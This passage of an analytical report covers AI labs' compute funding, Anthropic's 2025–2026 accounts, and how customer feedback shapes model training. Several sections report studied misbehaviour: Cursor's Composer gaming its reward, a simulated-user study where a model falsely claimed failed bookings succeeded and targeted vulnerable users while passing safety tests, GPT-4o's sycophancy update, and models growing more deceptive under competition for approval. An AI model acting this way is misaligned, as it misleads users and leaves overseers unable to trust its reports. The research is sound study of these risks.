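|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $2.51 |
| April–June 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $1.77 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $1.48 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.04 | about 2.4 | about $1.20 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 |

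Spending on chips came before the revenue to cover it, and at a loss, so sales did not simply pay for the chips. Revenue caught up with that spending around the start of 2026 and then quickly overtook it. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue grew nearly fifteenfold, while spending on compute grew fourfold.

The trend reversed in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent, but its spending on compute rose by 77 percent, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it used $5.0 billion of compute, half of the quarter's compute bill, under short-term contracts at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year ones. It also booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding such charges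 and stock-based pay, it still made a profit of 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Businesses supply most of this money. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by use brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and subscriptions brought in 21 percent. About 11,900 customers, each bringing in at least $100,000 over a year, accounted for 74 percent of the year's revenue. So Anthropic funds its research mainly by selling AI work to companies by volume, and much less through subscriptions to its chat assistant.

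### How much of the compute serves customers

Anthropic doesn't break its compute down by use. In its registration statement, which Gan quotes, the company says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan calculates from the financial statements that compute for paying customers was at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

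Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $8.9 billion in the first half. At most 27 percent of that first-half spending, or $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers. At least $6.5 billion went to other uses.

That $6.5 billion covers research and model development, but also free use of Claude and the staff's own use of it, so it is not the research budget alone. If free users accounted for $1 billion and ordinary office use for half a billion, research and model development would have had about $5 billion, or 56 percent of all compute. The accounts are also compatible with free users and office work having taken almost nothing, in which case the share would be 73 percent or more.

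Internal use is hard to classify even in principle, because when Claude writes the code for an experiment, the chips are running inference for research. This overlap is probably large and growing, since Anthropic warned in the amended statement that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

Serving customers was very profitable, whatever the exact split. It used at most $2.4 billion of compute and brought in $16.3 billion of revenue. That revenue also covered all the other compute and left about $7 billion towards salaries and everything else. In accounting terms, products financed research in the first half of 2026.

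Before Anthropic published any accounts, Epoch AI had estimated how its 2025 compute spending was split between training and inference. It used press reports that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40 percent, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. With revenue of $4.5 billion, this implied $2.7 billion for inference, or 40 percent of compute spending, slightly above the ceiling of 38 percent that Gan later derived. Epoch AI called its figures for Anthropic "somewhat speculative", but they seem to have been close.

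Epoch AI had better data for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
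| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

Z.ai spent nearly seven dollars on research compute for every dollar it earned, MiniMax spent almost three, and Anthropic spent about 90 cents. Weak sales evidently don't stop a company from putting most of its chips into research, though they may limit how many chips it has. Even when annualized, Z.ai's research compute cost less than a tenth of Anthropic's. This gap fits the claim that sales pay for research, but American export controls also restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy.

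OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Research compute very likely still grew alongside ChatGPT, since that only required OpenAI's total compute spending to rise by more than half. These estimates also presumably count ChatGPT's many free users as inference, whereas Gan's calculation groups Anthropic's free users with research, so the percentages may overstate the difference between the two companies.

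### Revenue and the hope of revenue

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look quite different from Anthropic's for 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Revenue therefore covered about 38% of costs, and the rest had to come mainly from investors who expected the company to earn far more later. Nobody can tell whose money funded the research, since OpenAI could spend any of it on anything, but sales alone could not have paid for both the research and the service.

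Investors also funded Anthropic before customers did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million for research on reliable and steerable AI. Later rounds raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion that May. In the first half of 2026, financing of all kinds brought in $110.8 billion, nearly seven times as much as sales did.

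By the end of June, Parekh reports, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz concludes that the company "has spent very little money", which is true of its investors' money, of which it had used about $9 billion. Its sales since 2023 add up to about $21 billion, so very roughly, customers had supplied more than two thirds of everything Anthropic had spent. This estimate ignores interest and the timing of bills. Three quarters of those sales came in the final six months, and until 2026 Anthropic depended on investors to cover its losses.

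The unspent money is for future compute. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Before the company stated a total, estimates based on its filing varied widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a much lower figure than Parekh, who got about $800 billion. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031. The second figure averages roughly $105 billion a year.

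At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year from sales, about enough to cover the first year of compute and nothing else. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, and its stock market listing in November added to that. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed the company itself as the seller of 97 percent of the shares on offer, so nearly all the proceeds were to go to Anthropic rather than to earlier investors. Even so, it can meet these compute commitments only if sales keep growing quickly or investors keep believing that they will. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, although those who pay by use don't need to commit to much in advance.

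Labs may have started selling products to pay for compute, but these contracts now give them another reason to sell. A lab that has promised to pay for chips through the 2030s has to find customers for a good part of them, even if it would have preferred to do something else.

The largest suppliers of computing power are also investors in the labs. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI received from all its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini describes. When one of them invests in a lab, some of the money comes back as payment for computing. A cloud company can therefore have a reason to invest even if it is unsure about the lab's products, and it can fund the lab with money from its much older businesses. This makes investment weaker evidence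 that AI sales drive AI development than it first appears.

Anthropic's investors, at least, have little formal control over the company. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake appoints most of the board. If commerce influences the company's research, it probably does so much more through the need for money than through shareholders' votes.

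### When customers and researchers want the same chips

Customers use chips that researchers want in the short term, but their payments help to buy more chips later. The accounts are consistent with both effects. Anthropic obtains most of its compute under multi-year commitments that it makes well before it uses the chips, so on any given day the supply is nearly fixed and customers and researchers have to share it. Renting at short notice provides chips sooner, but it is expensive, as the third quarter of 2026 shows.

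In its registration statement, Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and says that its strategy prioritises frontier research. It also says that demand for its compute has exceeded supply. Gan infers from these statements that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. If Gan is right, Anthropic values using a chip for research more than the revenue that the chip would earn from a customer.

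Any company can call itself a research lab, and doing so may please investors. The remark about demand is better evidence, because turning away paying customers loses revenue. However, a company with more customers than it can serve would normally charge more, yet Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Perhaps rivals' prices left Anthropic little choice, or the new models were cheaper to run. The shortage may also have eased by then for some models but not others.

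A lab that puts research ahead of today's customers may be doing so for commercial reasons, since it needs a better model to keep those customers next year. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. On that reading, the company prioritizes research to win later sales at the expense of present ones, and superintelligence and a successful business require much the same research, at least for now.

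The accounts also lower the estimate of how much products must increase a lab's total compute in order to help research. Under Gan's assumed split, they had to multiply it by about 1.8. If paying customers take only 27 percent of the total, the multiple falls to 1/0.73, or about 1.4. It would be nearer 1.6 if free users took another 10 percent of the total. However, labs with enough money can't always get the chips they want. Anthropic warns that its suppliers, who run AI products of their own, could put their own needs first.

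### Who should give up chips for safety

Gan's paper is mainly about where a lab would get the chips if a regulator wanted it to do more safety research, which gets only a small share of compute at present. Because compute is scarce, the chips would have to come from customers or from capability research.

In the model, taking chips from customers immediately reduces the service they receive but delays nothing. Taking chips from capability research doesn't affect current customers, but it delays both better models and the point when the research is complete and its chips become free for other uses. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, although the lab also spends longer running dangerous models.

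The better choice therefore depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use once the research is complete. In the baseline case, Gan finds that customers should give up the chips if they could then use more than 63.5 percent of all compute. If they could use every freed chip, their share would rise from 45 percent to 95 percent, so they should give up the chips. If they could use none, their share would stay at 45 percent, and capability research should give up chips too.

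Anthropic's accounts change this answer because its research share may be well above the 50 percent that Gan assumes. Under the model's square-root rule for research speed, the delay from taking one percentage point from research is inversely proportional to the research share. Over an 18-month period, the delay is about 3.4 days at a share of 50 percent and about 2.6 days at 65 percent. Once the share passes 64 percent (the similarity to 63.5 is a coincidence), the delay is so short that the point should come from research, whatever customers could do with the freed chips.

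At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that extra compute for safety should come from slowing capability research rather than from customers who are already short of compute.

This reading is reasonable but fragile, as Gan partly acknowledges. If we accept the 73 percent figure, free users and ordinary internal work would need to account for only nine points of it, or about $800 million in that half-year, to bring research back down to 64 percent.

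Other assumptions matter as much. With everything else at the baseline, each of these would reverse the answer in at least one case:

- Research speed might depend more strongly on compute. If it rose almost in proportion to compute (with an exponent above 0.85, where a square root is 0.5), customers should pay even if they could use none of the freed chips. With an exponent below 0.31, research should always pay.
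- Customers might value extra service differently. Gan assumes that its value rises with the square root of the amount. If extra service loses its value more slowly, customers should pay, and if it does so much faster, research should. Short-run evidence on how buyers respond to prices points to the second.
- Safety research might achieve much less than the model supposes. At under about a seventh of the assumed productivity, customers should pay in both cases, because slower progress would then mostly prolong the danger.
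- The regulator might ask for a larger sacrifice. The baseline limits customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. Above about 30 percent, research should pay too.

In the model, if customers give up enough chips to raise safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, and to 51 percent if the lab does more of the safety work early. The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, so these numbers are useful only for comparing policies.

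In Gan's model, the lab's stock of chips grows at the same rate whatever it sells, so customers never pay for research. If they do in reality, taking chips from customers would also reduce the money for the next chips and slow capability research after a delay. Gan argues that labs buy compute so far ahead that this would happen too late to matter. That assumption is less safe now that Anthropic has used $5 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter. Accounting for customers' funding of research would make Gan's case for taking chips from research somewhat stronger if the aim is to spare customers and keep the lab solvent, but weaker if the aim is to slow the lab down.

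### Would the money have come anyway?

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, nearly a sixteenfold increase, while its quarterly revenue grew about thirtyfold. Investors may have paid more because sales grew, but better models would also have raised both figures. Customers buy more from a lab whose model has improved, and investors who care only about eventual superintelligence would also pay more for that lab. Separating the two explanations would require a lab whose models improved while it sold nothing, or one whose sales grew while its models did not improve. Safe Superintelligence, which has attracted investors without a product, is the closest example of the first.

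The accounts also don't show what Anthropic would have done without customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving them. About 6 percent of the financing it received in those six months would have covered that amount. But investors gave that financing to a company whose sales were growing faster than almost any in history, and nobody knows how much they would have given to a company with an equally good model and no customers.

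Products look more necessary for funding the compute of the next few years than for funding the compute that trained the present models. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had spent roughly $30 billion in total, including money from both customers and investors. A government or one very rich company could have provided that much. But Anthropic has promised to pay $447.5 billion before 2031, more than the whole Apollo programme cost, and it is hard to see who would lend or give that much to a lab that never expected to sell anything.

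That conclusion applies only to Anthropic, though, and the larger question is about the whole industry. Google can pay for a great deal of compute with advertising revenue. If Anthropic had never found a customer, Google might have built similar models at about the same time, perhaps with some of the same chips.

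## How customers' use shapes what models learn

Customers give a lab information as well as money. When someone rates an answer, rewrites a model's code or gives up on a conversation, they leave a record of what did or didn't work, and the lab may be able to train on it. Depending on what the lab rewards, this training could make its models more capable or only more agreeable.

### How a rating changes a model

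OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and trains it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

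The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models and whether users like it. The weights on these signals strongly affect which answers score well. For example, a correct answer that users dislike scores well only if correctness counts for more than approval.

Customers' use can influence training in several ways. Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A single rating is of little use, because the next model may never write that answer again. A lab can train a second model to predict ratings and use its predictions as scores, or it can train the model on whole conversations that users liked. Users' behaviour also provides signals, such as whether they complain in the next message or keep the code that the model wrote. After training, the lab tests the new version,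 often tries it on a small share of users, then releases it and collects new ratings.

Labs can't train on everything their customers type. OpenAI says in *What if I want to keep my history on* that it trains by default on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, though users can switch this off. It leaves out data from business customers and from developers who build on its models unless they opt in. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI says that shared content helps improve its models' general capabilities and safety.

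Anthropic used to stand out from its competitors by not training on consumers' chats, as heise online's *Opt-out required* notes. In 2025 it changed its terms so that it may train on chats and coding sessions from Claude's Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allows it. After 8 October 2025, users had to choose whether to allow this before they could continue using Claude. If they agree, Anthropic keeps their data for five years (Anthropic, 2025). The change did not apply to commercial customers. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training* quotes the company as saying that a developer debugging code with a model provides "valuable signals" for future models.

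Anthropic gave up a selling point to train on consumers' conversations, so it presumably expected them to be useful. They may have improved later models, but Anthropic evidently didn't need them to compete in coding in 2025, because it had already built a coding assistant without them, and people were paying for it.

These policies also mean that labs get most of their money and most of their data from different customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, and most of them presumably have commercial terms that keep their work out of training. This is a problem for Reed's argument that AI needs practice on real jobs, because labs are least free to use records of whole jobs inside companies. Asking customers for more data could also reduce sales. Mowshowitz mentions concerns about data retention for the Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third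 quarter of 2026.

A lab can still study how people use its products without training on what they wrote. Anthropic used a method designed to protect privacy to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 percent in seven months. A lab can use findings like this to decide which skills to work on.

### Why coding is the strongest link

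Coding is the area where customers' demand and the labs' research needs overlap most, partly because customers pay so much for it. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's growth in the first five months of 2026 came mainly from business adoption and Claude Code. By contrast, users of Claude's business plan who don't code bring in less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped use at $1,500 per employee per month, which is a limit rather than an average but still far above $75.

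Code is also easy to train on. A lab can give a model a software project with a known bug, let it attempt a fix, and then run the project's tests, which provide a reward without anyone having to judge the fix. Coding skill is also useful for AI research, because researchers run their experiments, training and evaluations in software. If automated research is the decisive step towards superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project believes, customers who pay for better coding are also funding progress towards superintelligence.

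The labs now use this skill heavily themselves. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president put his company's share at about 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Google's chief executive said AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to the Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). The companies may count differently, so the small differences between these figures mean little.

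These percentages are much weaker evidence of how fast research is going. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

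OpenAI published more detailed figures in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than humans. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although OpenAI had much more compute by then.

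People still direct much of the work. At OpenAI, a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Anthropic's results suggest a similar division of labour. When it asked models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the speedup they achieved rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Models were much weaker at choosing what to do next. In 129 research sessions where the human had taken a detour, an AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. When the human had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

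In one Anthropic project, Claude agents chose their own experiments to study how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The problem also had a clear score, like the tasks on which commercial coding models do best.

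It is harder to say how much of this progress required customers. A lab with no customers would still have wanted to train this skill, because its own researchers are among the most demanding users of its coding models. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Over 21 working days, that is more than $12,600, over eight times Uber's monthly cap. A lab without customers could also have trained much of this skill on simulated projects.

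Customers probably make more difference to how broad the skill becomes. In June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 99.8 percent of the text that OpenAI's workers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3 percent at other organizations and 16.5 percent among individuals, according to a study described in Virtualization Review (2026). According to the study, OpenAI is an unusually favourable setting, partly because its work is so close to the systems it builds.

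People outside the labs also use coding agents for work other than coding. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* says that office workers make up about 20 percent of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, and that their number is growing over three times as fast as that of developers. They mostly make reports, spreadsheets, contracts and the like. According to OpenAI, the number of individual users who weren't developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and mid-2026. This growth gives a lab a reason to improve its models at work its own researchers rarely do, but it doesn't show that the models have improved as a result.

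### A coding model that learns from live use

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, has described the most direct use of customers' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how it retrains its coding model, Composer, while people are using it:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
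2. It turns users' responses into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep an edit.
3. It adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through tests to catch anything that has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The model is trained on real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated project can test whether code runs, but not easily whether a particular programmer wanted it. Training on real users could help with code that automatic graders accept but human maintainers would reject.

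In a test comparing versions of Composer on live users, the new version's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, its users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and it responded 10.3 percent faster. These gains are useful but modest, and live use seems to have refined a model that was already capable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that the later Composer 2.5 started from the openly available model Kimi 2.5, which Cursor trained further on a large amount of code and in simulated coding sessions.

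Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward after its monitoring showed that the model was editing less.

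Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is riskier with live users but also harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a task will notice it. That is plausible for a coding assistant that keeps asking questions, but less reassuring when the user can't see what went wrong.

This is good evidence that a company can learn from deployment, and it is stronger than a general improvement after release would be because it includes a comparison with live users. It doesn't show whether Cursor could have made the same gains by hiring programmers to test the model.

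### Training on approval

Problems are easier to produce when a model is rewarded only for making users happy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all the situations they tested. After each round of conversations, they trained it to repeat what users had liked and avoid what users had disliked.

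In one setting, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it. The model's harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

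Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from the information it had about them, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

The obvious remedies didn't work well. Mixing in safety examples, even up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some cases. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of booking at all.

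The users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote them to reward bad behaviour in particular situations, so the results don't show how many real people would do so. They cite a related study from the same period, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on feedback from real people in lower-stakes tasks could make a model better at misleading the people who evaluated it.

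### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a real product about five months later, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing people. They flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

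OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the effect the ratings caused.

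OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the users' positive response instead.

By Sunday 27 April, the model clearly wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

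Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models earlier and announce even subtle updates. It still considered user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and it did not promise to stop training on them.

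The episode partly supports OpenAI's case for gradual release, because wide use exposed a fault that its tests had missed. OpenAI also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But customers' ratings had probably helped cause the fault, so the episode is weaker evidence for learning from deployment than finding a fault unrelated to those ratings would be.

The flattery was also fairly easy to notice because so many people received it. A model that behaved badly only with the 2 percent of users who rewarded such behavior, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, might have had excellent average ratings. Two percent of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time would be 10 million people.

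### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested competition for an audience more directly. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. A model wrote two messages about the same subject, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages, and a second also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

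Another model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages in each area for false or harmful content. For the second method, the table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training, averaged over three checks.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
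| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. The clearest change was that disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. These posts beat the untrained model's 57.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no advantage. In one example, the trained model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts also became more popular, but contained less disinformation than before.

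Some of the other changes are very small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, while the counts for the untrained model had ranged from 18 to 26 across three checks. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain raised misleading claims by only 5.7 percent. The election figures in the summary combine a gain in votes for Llama with increases in disinformation and populism for Qwen.

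Training can also make a model less honest without making it more successful. Under the first training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches with misleading claims rose by 57 percent, from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, but the model gained almost no sales.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographics, such as age and income, instead of by short biographies. Populist language and misleading sales claims still increased. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results still support the finding that competing for approval can make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the audience.

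### What simulated customers leave out

Simulated audiences are good for showing that a mechanism can work. For example, a model that can raise its score by misleading an audience may learn to do so in training, even if no one asks for deception. Researchers can also change one factor at a time, such as the share of vulnerable users, without exposing real people to dangerous advice.

They can't show how often real customers reward deception. El and Zou did test some of their sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, very close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. But this shows only that the pitches appealed to people when they read them. In one example, a trained model said that a smartwatch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A buyer who found out that it wasn't silicone could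 return the product and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims and penalize false ones, which might reduce the problem.

The competition in *Moloch's Bargain* is also between messages, and it most closely resembles competition among sellers, politicians and influencers who use AI. No developer in the experiment has to decide whether to release a model early or spend less on safety. Games with human players can test those decisions more directly. *Moloch's Bargain* is better evidence about what a lab's customers might do with its models. El and Zou found that OpenAI's service refused to let them train a model on election content, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

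Real customers aren't a complete safeguard, though. Real people tried the GPT-4o update before its release and liked it, but they didn't have time to see how its behaviour would affect them.

### Finished work and approval

Models learn different things from customers who want finished work than from customers who want to feel good about an answer. Someone who wants a program to run needs the model to plan, use tools, recover from mistakes and keep going for hours, and these abilities are useful for much more than programming. Customers who want reassurance give the highest ratings to answers that agree with them, which can teach a model to be agreeable without making it better at anything else.

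Demand for finished work seems to have been the stronger influence on capability so far. It brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, and it has coincided with rapid progress in coding and in the labs' automation of their own research. A lab that follows its revenue will train models to complete jobs. But data policies let labs train more freely on consumers' chats than on companies' work, and a lab that relies on the feedback that is easiest to get may train its models to please users.

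Paying for work doesn't always reward good work, either. Labs that charge by the token earn more when a task uses more tokens, and a senior executive at Uber questioned whether the company's growing use of AI was producing features that its customers valued. Competition can correct this. Rijo reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. A cheaper model that does the same work helps customers and lets a lab run more experiments with the same chips.

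The difference between the two kinds of demand depends on whether the customer can check the result. The simulated users who wanted a flight were asking for finished work, but they rewarded the model for falsely reporting that it had booked one. Code is easier to check than most work, yet Anthropic says its staff now produce so much of it that human review has already become a bottleneck. If people start accepting changes they haven't read properly, a lab will be less able to judge an edit's quality by whether it survives.

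Training models on user satisfaction would matter most for automated research. A lab might train research agents partly on whether its researchers were satisfied with the agents' reports. If the researchers couldn't check the experiments, the agents could learn to report encouraging results, and the lab might then use those results to decide how to train its next model.

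## Powerful systems developed away from the market

Customers give a lab money and feedback on what works, but a lab might manage without either, as Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is trying to do. In 2026 other labs also built models that they withheld from most of their customers, and at least one important mathematical proof came from a model that the public couldn't use. None of these is an example of development entirely without a market, but each lacks a different part of one.

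### A lab with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and a business model that would protect its research from short-term commercial pressure. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI would avoid being "stuck in a competitive rat race". But the founders also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. SSI had no customers when they made this plan, which suggests that labs have reasons to hurry besides selling products.

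In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Patel asked Sutskever how a lab with $3 billion could keep up with labs that had raised far more. Sutskever answered that much of the other labs' compute goes to inference. A product also needs engineers and salespeople, and its features take up researchers' time. After subtracting all this, he said, the difference in what is left for research is much smaller.

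Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. Sutskever then argued that bigger labs spread their research compute over many projects, so each project gets only part of it.

Anthropic's accounts, published a year later, count against the first part of this argument. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. SSI has raised about $8 billion in total, which would cover a little over seven months of that spending. Having no customers frees some of SSI's chips, but far too few to close the gap.

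Sutskever's better argument is that a lab doesn't need the most chips to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the boom in neural networks, used two graphics chips. Sutskever says no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he thinks equals about two of today's.

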